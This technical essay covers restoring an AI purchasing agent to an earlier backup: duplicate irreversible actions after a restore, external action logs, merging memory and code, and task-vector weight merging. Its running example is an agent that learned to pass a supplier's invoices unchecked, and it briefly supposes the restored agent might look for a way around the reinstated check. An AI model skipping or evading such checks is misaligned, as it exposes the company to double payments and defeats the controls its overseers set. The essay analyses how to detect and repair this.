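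In one experiment, the coding agent Claude Code used Qwen3-32B as its language model and was connected to simulated services, including a bank that rejects transfers with a repeated reference number. The backup was made after the agent finished its checks but before it took an irreversible action. In all 10 runs with a restore, the agent took the action again. It never did so in 10 runs without a restore, so ordinary model errors do not explain the duplicates.

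This happened because the restored model wrote a new request and made up a new reference number instead of resending the original, so the bank treated it as a different payment. Lowering the model's randomness does not reliably prevent this. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in graphics chips can change the output even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next piece of text.

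The test was small, with ten runs of one model on simulated services, and the backup was taken at the worst possible point. The result shows what happens after a restore to that point, but not how often such restores happen. The paper also reports no runs in which the surrounding software, rather than the model, supplied the reference number. That change alone would probably have prevented most of the duplicate transfers.

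Zheng and colleagues also tested single-use approvals. After a restore, the agent again held an approval it had already used. When the approval service checked only that the digital signature was genuine, it accepted the used approval in both attempts. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The list worked because it was stored outside the agent, so the restore did not change it. Similarly, a user of Vault, a widely used store for passwords and access keys, reported that a single-use key reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of Vault's database, and that the key could not be cancelled.

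Zheng and colleagues examined public reports about 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found related problems in all 12. Users of CrewAI described emails going out twice, and users of n8n described repeated charges. According to the documentation for Google's framework, rewinding a session does not undo its external effects. A Cursor user found that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. These reports show that the problem is common enough for users to notice, but complaints can't establish how often it occurs.

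### Five faults in 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues measured fault rates after a restore, although in tasks where an agent seldom deals with outsiders. They tested five systems that save and restore agents. LangGraph and CrewAI save the progress of the workflow, such as messages and results. Hermes and Cline mainly save the project's files, and E2B saves an entire virtual computer, including running programs. Each system worked through 347 tasks from two benchmarks, mostly in a command line, a database or a simulated household, for a total of 1,735 runs. For each run, the researchers used the system's own restore function to restore one randomly chosen backup, then checked for five faults.

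| Fault after the restore | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup omits a part the agent needs | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| The backup combines parts from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Repeating a step gives a different result | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
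| An outside action has no record in the agent | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

A backup may lack a needed part. For example, it might hold the purchasing agent's note that it has tested a new invoice script but not the script itself. Even if nothing is missing, parts from different moments may not match. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, and Hermes restores the files but undoes only the latest exchange of the conversation. E2B showed neither fault because it saves everything inside the virtual computer at the same moment. The company's full midnight backup should give the purchasing agent the same protection if it does save all five components at the same moment.

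The other three faults involve the outside world or chance, and a more complete backup cannot remove them. An agent may resume with a list of employees allowed to see confidential documents, although one of them has since left. It may also repeat a random check and get a more favorable result. In Wu and colleagues' example, a random selection of tests finds a defect, but the agent fails before saving the result. After the restore, a new selection misses the defect and the faulty program is released. Even E2B repeated a step with a different result in about half of its runs.

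These figures count hazards, not all of which lead to damage. A repeated step counted as a fault if its result differed in a way that could affect the outcome of the task. The detection looks reliable except for missing records, where the automatic method overlooked about one case in ten. Language models sorted the cases, but the researchers also labelled every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported faults were real.

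The 2.3% for actions without a record is weak evidence about a purchasing agent, because few of the benchmark tasks had any lasting effect on an outside service, whereas the purchasing agent sends orders and approves invoices all day. The share of runs in which the outside world had changed probably also understates the risk of a long lost period. Each restore in these tests took place within a single task, so the world had little time to change, while the purchasing agent's suppliers have had 60 days.

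Wu and colleagues also counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depends on when they are read, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. A note in the day-30 copy that reads "delivery is due next week" was right when the agent wrote it but is wrong on day 90. If the agent writes the date instead, the restored version can at least see that the delivery should already have arrived.

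### A record that never goes back

The company needs a record of the agent's actions in the outside world that stays in place when everything else returns to day 30. *Principles for Inconsistency* (2009), a paper on transactions in business software, similarly advises that audit entries should survive even if the transaction fails. It adds that software cannot undo actions in the real world, so it must compensate for them.

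Zheng and colleagues turn this into a design for agents, also named ACRFence. A program sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call that the agent cannot reverse, along with its details and the tool's response. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change from one attempt to the next, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that express a purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. What follows depends on the comparison:

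- If the call has the same purpose as one in the log, the program returns the old response and does not carry out the call. An agent that tries to pay the same machine supplier €6,000 again gets back the confirmation from day 30.
- If the call differs in purpose, the program blocks it, shows the earlier entry and requires the agent to declare a new branch, meaning a separate line of work with its own identifier. An order for 500 boxes in place of the 400 on record would need such a declaration.
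- If the call relies on a used approval, the program tells the agent so before the attempt.

A restored agent may have good reason to act differently, and this design allows it to, but not without someone noticing. The older systems did not need this choice because they assumed exact repetition.

An agent can also fail between taking an action and recording it, and neither order of the two steps prevents errors. If the agent acts first, the action goes unrecorded and the agent repeats it. If it records first, the record shows an action that never happened, and the agent skips it. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows with payments, messages or changes to online resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 cases, and recording first went wrong in 93.

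An entry with a status can close most of this gap. The agent's software writes "pending" with a fixed reference number, sends the request with that number, and then changes the entry to "done". If a failure interrupts the process, the restored agent finds the pending entry and asks the bank whether a payment with that number exists. Cordon uses a similar distinction and keeps enough evidence after a failure to show whether an action was completed, abandoned, still pending or later compensated. The method works only if the bank can look up the number or reject a second request that carries it, and Wu and colleagues note that many of the services agents deal with may offer neither.

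Each entry in the record should also include its own copy of the reason for the promise, because the restore removes the notes that led to it and a link to them would point to nothing. The entry can also hold instructions for reversing an action. Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew that scripts for critical tasks should write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact opposite operation. A company can cancel an order for boxes, at least until the supplier ships them, but it usually can't reverse a bank transfer and has to ask for its money back.

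### Where the record falls short

Nobody has yet shown that ACRFence works. Zheng and colleagues tested the faults it should prevent, but they had not built the system, and they say its comparison model could misjudge calls. If the model mistakes a new payment for an old one, the agent receives confirmation of a payment that never happened. If it mistakes a repeated payment for a new one, the agent can pay twice just by declaring a branch.

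The comparison is much harder when the lost period is long. Zheng and colleagues designed it for an agent that restarts moments after a failure and tries the same step again. The purchasing agent restarts 60 days later and has new work to do. If it orders 200 rolls of tape from the same supplier every month, the order it places on day 90 will look exactly like the logged order from day 60, although the company needs both. An order number or a delivery month could distinguish them, but only if the agent's software attaches one to every order. After a long gap, it is probably better to give the restored agent a list of everything still open than to wait for it to repeat itself.

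Promises made in ordinary language are hard to list. A log of tool calls records that the agent sent an email on day 70, but the email may contain a fixed price, a delivery date and an offer to consider a larger order next year. Someone has to read it to find out what the company owes. Some commitments never pass through a tool, for instance when a clerk relies on the agent's habit of confirming deliveries by ten in the morning.

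The record also cannot show whether the assumptions in the backup still hold, such as a supplier's bank details or which staff may approve orders. The agent has to check these again, and Wu and colleagues found no system that does so automatically after a restore. The company must then settle each open commitment by keeping it, cancelling it or paying for the damage, and this work makes up *S*. The record shortens the search for commitments but does not reduce *S*.

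The log can also pass on the fault that the company wanted to remove. It lists every invoice that the purchasing agent approved without checking, and an agent that reads the list as a guide to normal practice may pick up the habit again. The company still needs those entries, because the restore did not recover the money it paid twice. The accountant can use them to find which invoices to check and what to claim back from the supplier, since the day-30 version of the agent cannot provide this information from memory.

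## Can new memories, code and tools be merged into the earlier version?

If the company saves the day-90 purchasing agent before restoring the day-30 version, it can try to merge useful changes made after day 30 into the restored version. Memories, instructions, code and tool descriptions suit this because software can compare them note by note or line by line. Weights have no separate notes or lines, so merging them requires other methods.

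### A three-way merge

Programmers merge text with tools such as git, which compares two edited copies of a file with the version they both started from. Git needs the starting version because a line that appears in only one copy could be one person's addition or the other's deletion. If only one person changed a line, git keeps the change. If both changed it in different ways, git reports a conflict and a person decides.

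For the purchasing agent, the starting version is the backup. One edited copy is the current version, and the other is a draft of the wanted result, which is the earlier version plus any corrections the staff have written into it. Without corrections, the draft is identical to the day-30 backup, so every difference counts as a change found only in the current version. The merge keeps all of these changes and produces the day-90 agent again, including its bad habit.

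Suppose the accountant rewrites the rule about the supplier's invoices in the draft. During the lost period, the agent changed or added three notes about that supplier:

| Note | Backup | Current version | Draft of the wanted result | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Invoices | Check against the order | Pass unchecked | Check every one, without exception | Conflict, so a person decides |
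| Clearing time | No note | One day | No note | One day |

The merge correctly keeps the 60-day terms, which the supplier does accept, and it flags the harmful rule. But it keeps the one-day clearing time without any warning, because nobody else edited that note. The invoices cleared in a day only because the agent did not check them, and they may take three days once the checks resume. An agent that expects one day could promise payment too early, or it could treat the check as a delay and look for a way around it, which could lead it back to the rule the company removed.

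Even the conflict over the rule appears only because the agent and the accountant happened to change the same note. If the agent had filed its rule separately, under "reliable suppliers", the merge would keep both the rule and the correction, and the agent would follow whichever one its search found.

A person can judge three notes, but 60 days of work may produce hundreds, and agents are not good at choosing which to keep. In the trading tests by Lin and colleagues, agents that improved their own skills often wrote candidate updates that would have substantially raised their scores on unseen tasks, but the updates they kept consistently did worse. The agents also had trouble giving up outdated rules. When the researchers changed a market pattern the agents had already learned, no method adapted reliably after two examples of the new pattern. The company should not count on the restored agent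 to notice that the clearing time is wrong.

### Code and tools

Code is easier to merge in one respect, because someone can run the result. Suppose that on day 55 the agent edited its payment script to skip the delivery-note lookup for the trusted supplier. Nobody else changed those lines, so git merges the edit without a conflict. Now that the company knows what went wrong, it can write a test that feeds the script two invoices for the same goods, which would expose the missing lookup.

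Some changes only work together. If a supplier's website began to count in pallets on day 50, the agent may have updated both its ordering script and the note that explains how to use it. A company that accepts the script without the note could receive 400 pallets when it wanted 400 boxes. Later updates also build on earlier ones, so a skill from day 80 may call a script from day 45. The company therefore often has to accept or reject changes as a group, and it needs to know which ones belong together.

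A new tool's script and description merge like any other text, but its access key works only if the supplier still accepts it.

### Records of origin

For each note, an origin record lists the notes and documents the agent used to produce it. The 60-day terms came from an email the supplier sent on day 41. The clearing time came from three weeks of payments the agent made under the harmful rule. With these records, software can start at the rule and follow the links forward to the clearing time, although the two notes share hardly any words.

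Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, build a repair method on such links. When someone deletes or corrects a note, or a tool changes, the method works in this order:

- It collects everything that descends from the bad note, through any number of links, and withdraws it all from use before repairing anything.
- It looks for a way to rebuild each withdrawn item from sources that are still valid. It can repeat a calculation, for example, or have a model write a summary again. Items with no valid source stay out.
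- It tests each rebuilt item and returns it to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, so the method chooses the set of items that maximises

Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> (*v*<sub>i</sub> − λ*c*<sub>i</sub>), where *x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>j</sub> whenever item *i* needs item *j*

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the method rebuilds item *i* and 0 otherwise, *v*<sub>i</sub> is the item's value, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ is the weight given to cost. With λ at 0.3, as in the paper's main tests, a corrected clearing time with a value of 1 and a cost of 5 is not worth rebuilding on its own, since 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. But if a cash forecast with a value of 10 and a cost of 4 needs it, the pair is worth (10 − 0.3 × 4) − 0.5 = 8.3, and the method rebuilds both.

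Zhao and colleagues compared their method with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, on records of tool use and long series of linked tasks. After a source changed, the six systems could still give the agent between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items. Their method gave it none, but this follows from the method's design, because the researchers supplied complete records of where the items came from.

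After a correction, repair made 45.1% of the potentially repairable items in the tool records usable again, and 33.1% of those in the linked tasks. After a deletion, the figures were 22.4% and 5.1%. Attempting every possible repair raised none of these figures by more than four percentage points, so the available material was what limited repair. A deletion removes an input that the derived items need, while a correction supplies a replacement. The company should therefore replace the harmful rule with the right one instead of just deleting it.

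The assumption that records are complete is hard to meet. The purchasing agent worked out the clearing time from its payment log, which lists dates and amounts but not the rule behind each payment. If the agent's software records only which documents the agent read, those records will miss the link from the rule to the clearing time. The software would also have to record which notes were in use each time the agent acted, so that the clearing time could be traced back through the payments to the rule.

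The level of detail in the record also matters. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of record in an assistant's memory of one invented person's year. The first listed only each item's source, such as the calendar. Because every source kept receiving new entries, this kind marked over 99% of the unchanged items as out of date too. The second listed the particular entries that the model had cited. It caught every case in which the person changed a definition, but it missed new entries that should have counted towards an item later. For the purchasing agent, a record that reads only "from the mailbox" could cause the 60-day terms to be removed along with the bad notes.

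### Rebuilding a note correctly

Finding the bad notes does not guarantee good replacements. Xu and colleagues' assistant stored conclusions such as a list of "important contacts", which the person defined by how many meetings they had had with someone recently. The researchers then changed the definition. A memory that never noticed the change gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. One that noticed nearly every change and asked its language model to work out the values again was right for 6.7%. The paper separates the two failures with the equation

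accuracy = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

where *m* is the share of changes the memory missed, *r* is the share of rebuilt items that are right, and *a* is the share of the missed items that are right anyway. Better detection lowers *m*, which helps only if *r* is higher than *a*.

The four openly available models in the study, all small, rebuilt at most 25% of such values correctly, against at least 91% for an exact calculation. A stronger Claude model came close to the exact calculation when it could see every relevant entry, and the small models did much better when they wrote a program to compute the value from structured records. This suggests that agents that may be restored to an earlier version would benefit from saving the programs they use to calculate values, along with the results. For example, if the purchasing agent saves the program that calculates the clearing time, the company can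 rerun it on checked invoices only.

### Summaries that blend many experiences

Agents often condense old notes to save space, and a summary can mix good and bad experience so thoroughly that nobody can separate them afterwards. Suppose the agent writes that packaging invoices take 2.2 days to clear on average. The figure covers 50 invoices: 20 unchecked ones that took one day each and 30 checked ones that took three. Anyone who knows the number of unchecked invoices and their average can remove them:

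(50 × 2.2 − 20 × 1) / 30 = 3 days

If the agent kept only the 2.2, it cannot recover the correct figure, because many different mixtures give the same average. Prose is harder to correct, because the agent cannot subtract an experience from a sentence such as "packaging suppliers are dependable and their paperwork rarely needs attention", even if it knows exactly which experiences went into it. A record of origin shows that the harmful rule influenced the sentence, but the agent can only fix this by discarding the sentence and writing a new one from the original notes. If it deleted those notes after summarising them, the good experience in the summary is lost along with the bad.

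Ding and colleagues found that researchers judge summaries in agent memory mainly by how much they help an agent recall, so a summary can score well after losing its sources. They describe a 2026 study by Kwon in which an agent whose memory kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than one with an empty memory, because it trusted the conclusion and had no grounds for correcting it. Saving the source before the conclusion solved the problem. They also cite MEME, a benchmark that tests whether a change to one note reaches the notes that depend on it. Scores on two of its tasks were 3% and 1%.

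### When other copies hold the harmful note

Suppose the company runs a second copy of the purchasing agent for another warehouse, and both copies write to a shared memory. If the company restores only the first copy, that copy will retrieve the harmful rule from the shared memory the next time it looks up the supplier. Restoring the shared memory to day 30 as well would remove the rule, but it would also erase 60 days of the second copy's notes.

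Deleting the rule from the shared memory is not enough if the second copy has also stored it privately. At the next merge, the rule is in the second copy but not in the day-30 backup or the restored agent, as a useful new note would be, so the merge adds it again. Databases prevent this with a tombstone, a marker that replaces a deleted entry and keeps later merges from restoring it. But a tombstone blocks only the entry it names, so if the second copy has reworded the rule or drawn conclusions from it, the company again needs records of origin to find those versions and conclusions.

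Two copies can also learn from each other in a circle, when a note by the first supports a note by the second, which then supports another by the first. Zhao and colleagues' method does not try to rebuild items in such a circle, so they stay withdrawn. Its order of work still suits shared memory, where every copy should stop using the affected notes before repairs start. Ding and colleagues warn that a bad note can spread through shared memory faster than checks on individual agents can contain it. They found little research on who may order a deletion from shared memory, or who confirms that it has reached every agent.

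### Version control for agent memory

Some recent systems keep a history of an agent's memory, as git does for code, but most of them are better at going back than at merging. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete snapshot of the memory after every change. A user can ask in plain language to undo something, and the system searches short descriptions of the snapshots for the right one. It chose the correct snapshot first time in 20.5% of cases on one set of long conversations. For another set, the paper reports 33.4% in its results table and 39.4% in its text. The company would do better to find the first snapshot that contains the rule and restore the one before it by number, because this involves no guessing.

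Su and colleagues also tested whether a model can ignore what it learned later. They gave the agent a full conversation, asked it to return to an earlier point and then questioned it as if the rest had not happened. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, restoring a snapshot scored 36.1%. Showing the model the full history and telling it to disregard the later part scored 19.3%, and giving it only the instruction, with its memory unchanged, scored 2.3%. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason to remove a harmful note from the merged memory instead of leaving it in with a warning.

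ChronoMem deletes all later snapshots when it restores an earlier one, so a company that uses it must first copy the lost period's notes elsewhere. It cannot keep two lines of history side by side or merge them. Su and colleagues call adding these abilities conceptually straightforward. I agree about keeping two lines, but merging them is harder, as in the case of the clearing-time note. They also describe Git-Context Controller, which offers commits, branches and merges for the reasoning and code context an agent builds up while it works, and Google's Memory Revisions, which keeps a separate history of each memory. With Memory Revisions, the company could restore the invoice rule alone, but the clearing time would stay as it is.

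Such systems are still rare. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any way to roll something back. None of the works from before 2025 did, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. The survey found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds after memory has gone bad, or what resources it uses. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' paper, which the survey discusses and which measures both after deletions and corrections.

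The number 27 is uncertain. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. An error of that size could not close the gap between 27 and 269. The total also combines three abilities: returning an agent's memory to an earlier state, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey gives no separate counts, and it calls the total "conservative" for the easiest of these in one passage and "generous" in another. It has no category for merging, so the 27 may include systems that, like ChronoMem, can restore an earlier state but carry nothing newer into it.

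## Can changes to the weights be merged into the earlier version?

The purchasing agent also learns through its weights, in a short round of training every evening. A weight carries no label, so the company cannot go through the changes one by one and decide which to keep, as it can with the agent's notes. It can still do arithmetic on them. Subtracting the weights in one night's backup from those in the next gives the change that one evening of training made to each weight. Such a difference is a task vector:

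τ = θ<sub>after</sub> − θ<sub>before</sub>

θ stands for all the model's weights, listed in a fixed order, so τ is a list of the same length. Gabriel Ilharco, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They found that adding several task vectors to one model gave it several skills. Subtracting a vector could remove an unwanted behaviour, such as writing toxic text, while the model kept its performance on other tasks.

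The company can therefore add the good differences to the day-30 version, or subtract the bad one from the day-90 version. If all the differences come from the agent's own training history, both routes end at the same weights. The current version is the backup plus every change since:

θ<sub>90</sub> = θ<sub>30</sub> + τ<sub>good</sub> + τ<sub>bad</sub>

Subtracting τ<sub>bad</sub> from the current weights leaves the backup plus τ<sub>good</sub>. This differs from adding τ<sub>good</sub> to the backup directly only if the company produces one of the vectors separately, for example by training a copy of the backup.

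### Why the order of updates matters

Each evening's training starts with the weights from earlier evenings and corrects their errors, so a later update depends on the earlier ones, including the bad one. For example, a model might have only two weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, which both start at 1. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub> × *w*<sub>2</sub>, and the right output is 3.

| State of the model | *w*<sub>1</sub> | *w*<sub>2</sub> | Output |
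|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After a bad update to *w*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After a good update to *w*<sub>2</sub> | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After undoing the bad update | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last output is neither the old value of 1 nor the target of 3. The good update added 0.5 to *w*<sub>2</sub>, which was enough while *w*<sub>1</sub> was 2. Training from the backup would have needed to add 2 to *w*<sub>2</sub>.

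The company could try adding the good difference at a different strength. Quadrupling it from 0.5 to 2 brings the output back to 3. But this works only because the right answer is known and the model has a single lesson to recover. A real task vector contains many lessons, and a strength that repairs one may overshoot on another.

Large networks also multiply weights together, since each layer transforms the output of the layer before. Low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trained change to a fixed model, does so even within a layer, because that change is the product of two small tables of numbers. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that merging the two tables separately can give poor results. A company that trains its agent this way should multiply the tables first and then add or subtract the products.

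*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same difficulty in a method for making a model forget particular data. The developer logs the weight update from each training batch and later subtracts the updates from the batches that contained the data. If a model trains on three batches and the developer subtracts the second update, the result differs from a model trained only on the first and third, because the third update was computed from weights that included the second. After removing many batches, the developer has to train the model a little more to restore its performance.

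### Finding the bad difference

The developer must start keeping such a log before anything goes wrong. According to *Revisiting the Past* (2025), the log has to include the full update for every training step that might need undoing and a record of which examples were in each batch. The paper reports no known case of anyone doing this for a large language model. Storage can be a problem. If the purchasing agent has 10 billion weights of two bytes each and trains for 100 steps an evening, 60 evenings of logs take up 120 terabytes, compared with 1.2 terabytes for 60 nightly backups.

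The nightly backups are too coarse to isolate the habit, though. The agent kept passing the supplier's invoices unchecked after day 30, and each evening's training included those invoices. Most of the 60 differences therefore contain a little of the habit and a lot of useful learning. If the company subtracts only the difference from day 30, whatever the later evenings added to the habit stays in the weights, and if it subtracts all 60, it has restored the backup.

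It could instead approximate the bad vector. *Revisiting the Past* proposes undoing the influence of chosen data using existing checkpoints instead of logged updates. For the purchasing agent, one version of this would be to train a copy of the day-30 weights on only the unchecked invoices, then subtract the resulting weight change from the current weights.

How well that works depends on what else the agent learned from those invoices. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives proofs for a simplified setting, in which a network of the type behind most language models learns yes-or-no classification tasks. Adding vectors works if the tasks are unrelated or aligned. Subtracting one works if the unwanted task is unrelated to the others or contradicts them. The purchasing agent may meet neither condition for subtraction, because it learned to trust the supplier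 and to read the supplier's paperwork from the same documents, and the company wants to keep the second skill.

### How badly updates interfere

Almost all experiments on merging weights combine models trained on different tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. The company wants to combine changes from two versions of one agent that does one job, so these experiments are only indirect evidence of how well merging would work for it. It could work better or worse. One evening's work resembles the next, so the two sets of changes may conflict less than changes for unrelated tasks, but they probably also affect more of the same weights.

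Interference is the damage that an update learned for one task does to the model's behaviour on another. Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, set out the ideal case, a property called weight disentanglement, which they take from earlier work by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. If *M*(*x*; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for the input *x*, a merged model has this property when

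- *M*(*x*; θ<sub>merged</sub>) = *M*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub>) for every input *x* that belongs to task *t*
- *M*(*x*; θ<sub>merged</sub>) = *M*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub>) for every input that belongs to none of the tasks

θ<sub>0</sub> is the common starting point. The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, which the purchasing agent's inputs do all the time, since one invoice can bear on a supplier's prices, its payment terms and its reliability. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) states a related condition for adding vectors, that the knowledge in them must lie in roughly orthogonal directions, meaning directions that have no component in common.

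Merging separately trained updates can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on a task. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) started with eight copies of one image model, each fine-tuned on a different task. The copy that read house numbers was right 97.6% of the time. When the researchers added the other seven copies' task vectors at full strength, its accuracy fell to 41.0%, even though its own update was unchanged.

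Interference also grows with the number of tasks. In the same study, plain task arithmetic on the smaller image model averaged 71.1% with eight tasks, 65.4% with fourteen and 61.3% with twenty, while the separate models averaged between 90.9% and 92.8%. Sixty evenings of purchasing are more alike than sixty different tasks, so the company should expect less damage than it would from merging sixty specialist models.

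### Predicting interference from the backup

It would help to know the effect of a difference before adding it. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested a forecast on the same kind of image model. They took a model fine-tuned on task A and calculated what adding a fraction α of task B's vector would do to its outputs:

forecast = α · *J*<sub>A</sub>(θ) · τ<sub>B</sub>

*J*<sub>A</sub>(θ) records how much each output on task A changes when each weight changes slightly, starting from the weights θ. The main question is which weights to use. Hidekel and Raviv tried both the model that would receive the update and the pretrained model from which training on every task had started. They then added the vector at 20% strength and measured the cosine between the forecast and the actual change, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

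The forecast at the receiving model scored 0.949, while the one at the common origin scored 0.122 and was almost useless. The two-weight model shows how this happens. Adding 0.5 to *w*<sub>2</sub> raises the output by 0.5 in the backup, where *w*<sub>1</sub> is 1, but by 1 after the bad update, where *w*<sub>1</sub> is 2.

Going back along the path of the model's own training, as a restore does, made the forecast worse. Distance from the receiving model was not the cause, since a forecast made equally far away in a random direction scored 0.945. Most of the shift came early. The response to the other task's vector had turned by 45 degrees after about 16 training steps and stopped turning by about step 50, when the weights had made only a fifth of their eventual movement.

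Suppose the company first trains the day-30 version to check every invoice, and then adds the good differences. Testing those differences on the untouched backup could mislead the company, even if the corrective training took only one evening. It should test them on the model that will receive them. In small trials with language models, however, the origin was a better guide than this suggests. For Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, the forecast scored 0.53 to 0.54 at the origin and 0.97 to 0.98 at the receiving model. An agent that keeps training on the same job may also shift less than an image model that has just started on a new task.

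The forecast is accurate only for small additions. For complete merges, a forecast based on a single measurement at the receiving model missed the merged model's accuracy by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. Using two measurements along the path from the receiving model to the merged one cut the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

Hidekel and Raviv also used such readings to adjust how strongly each vector counts in a merge. The adjustment improved one six-task merge by 3.1 points when they took the readings at the merged model, but made it 3.8 points worse when they took them at the common origin. It needs a few dozen unlabelled examples per task and the separately trained models' answers to them. The company could supply both for ordinary purchasing work by running the saved day-90 version on past invoices and orders, as long as it leaves out the invoices that the agent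 wrongly trusted.

### Training updates to interfere less

Ramesh and colleagues try to prevent the damage by retraining each specialised model briefly before the merge. The retraining minimises a sum of two errors:

*L* = *L*<sub>preserve</sub> + λ · *L*<sub>interfere</sub>

Retraining minimizes two errors. The first is the difference between the retrained model and the original specialist on the specialist's own task. The second, weighted by λ, is the difference between the retrained model and the pretrained starting model on the other specialists' tasks. The update should then perform its own task and leave the model's behavior on the other tasks unchanged. The researchers set λ to 1.

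The model that reads house numbers kept 94.9% accuracy when the retrained vectors of the other seven tasks were added to it, compared with 41.0% for the original vectors. The gains for language models were smaller. With five specialists based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best merge averaged 66.0 on five benchmarks without retraining and 68.9 with it. For Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 71.3 and 72.1. Retraining helped one merging method much more. Its score for following instructions on Llama had dropped to 18.1, and retraining raised it to 60.1.

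These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the main tests retrained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. In a check with eight image tasks, retraining on these questions gained 3.3 points over merging without retraining, while retraining on separate validation inputs gained 2.6. So most of the benefit remains when the developer does not have the test questions.

The company could use this idea before it knows of any fault. Each evening, while training the agent on the day's lessons, it could also penalise the agent for answering unrelated questions differently from the night before. Each night's change to the weights would then be more self-contained and easier to remove later. Ramesh and colleagues tested updates made side by side, not one after another, so it is unclear how well this would work over 60 evenings. The penalty would also add computation to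 every night's training, even if the company never restores a backup.

After a fault, the company could retrain the day-90 version to keep its answers on ordinary work but go back to the day-30 version's answers on the trusted supplier's invoices. This is essentially distillation rather than adding or subtracting weights.

### What makes a merge collapse

One could blame a failed merge on the interaction between updates, the part of the result that neither produces alone. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested this explanation. He ran the same prompt through four versions of a language model and combined their internal states at each layer:

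*I* = *h*<sub>AB</sub> − *h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub> + *h*<sub>0</sub>

*h*<sub>0</sub> is the state of the base model, *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> are the states with only update A and only update B, and *h*<sub>AB</sub> is the state with both. If the effects of the two updates add up, *I* is zero. For the outputs in the two-weight example, *I* is 3 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5.

Zhu then erased *I* from models merged at strengths high enough to ruin their coding ability. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, erasing it near the output left the coding score at 0.40 in all three training runs. In a model with 7 billion weights, erasing it recovered at most 4%. Zhu concludes that the separate changes themselves cause the collapse and that the interaction only accompanies them. Changing the strengths of the updates did change the model's behaviour.

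The evidence is limited to a single-author preprint on three small models, all trained by low-rank adaptation. Zhu tested the collapse in two of them. In the study's favour, Zhu fixed 81 predictions before collecting the data and reports the ones that failed.

A good difference can therefore break the company's restored agent just by moving the weights too far, even if it doesn't clash with anything in the agent. So it is worth trying several strengths even when the differences seem unrelated. The result does not make subtraction safer. In the two-weight example, undoing the bad update removes both the 1 it added by itself and the 0.5 that came from the interaction.

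Zhu also found that the format of a test can hide interference. On the same 60 coding prompts, measured interference fell from 6.91 to 0.34 percentage points when he added an instruction template. The interaction itself did not shrink, but the template made the updates' main effects about 13 times larger, and the measure divides by those effects. A merged purchasing agent could therefore show little interference in one test format and still behave oddly in another, so the company should test it on real invoices in the form in which they arrive.

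### Does longer separate training make merging worse?

If merging gets harder the longer two versions train apart, a 60-day lost period not only puts more learning at stake than a six-day one but also makes that learning harder to merge back. Two studies measured the effect of training time directly, with partly conflicting results. Both tested simple averaging, which takes the mean of the models' weights, and TIES, which discards the smallest changes to the weights. Where models change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the changes in the majority direction.

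| Models | Extra training before the merge | Simple averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, all weights trained (Horoi and colleagues) | From 256 to 2,048 steps | No loss | −2.0 points |
| Image model, low-rank adaptation (Horoi and colleagues) | From 128 to 2,048 steps | −5.1 points | −16.2 points |
| Qwen 3.5 language models, low-rank adaptation (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*) | Up to five times the best length for each model alone | −14 to −23 points | Up to 2.5 to 8.7 points better |

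In the first row, the separate models kept improving, from an average accuracy of 88.4% to 90.0%, but their merges got worse under every method except simple averaging. Models that are better at their own tasks can therefore produce a worse merged model.

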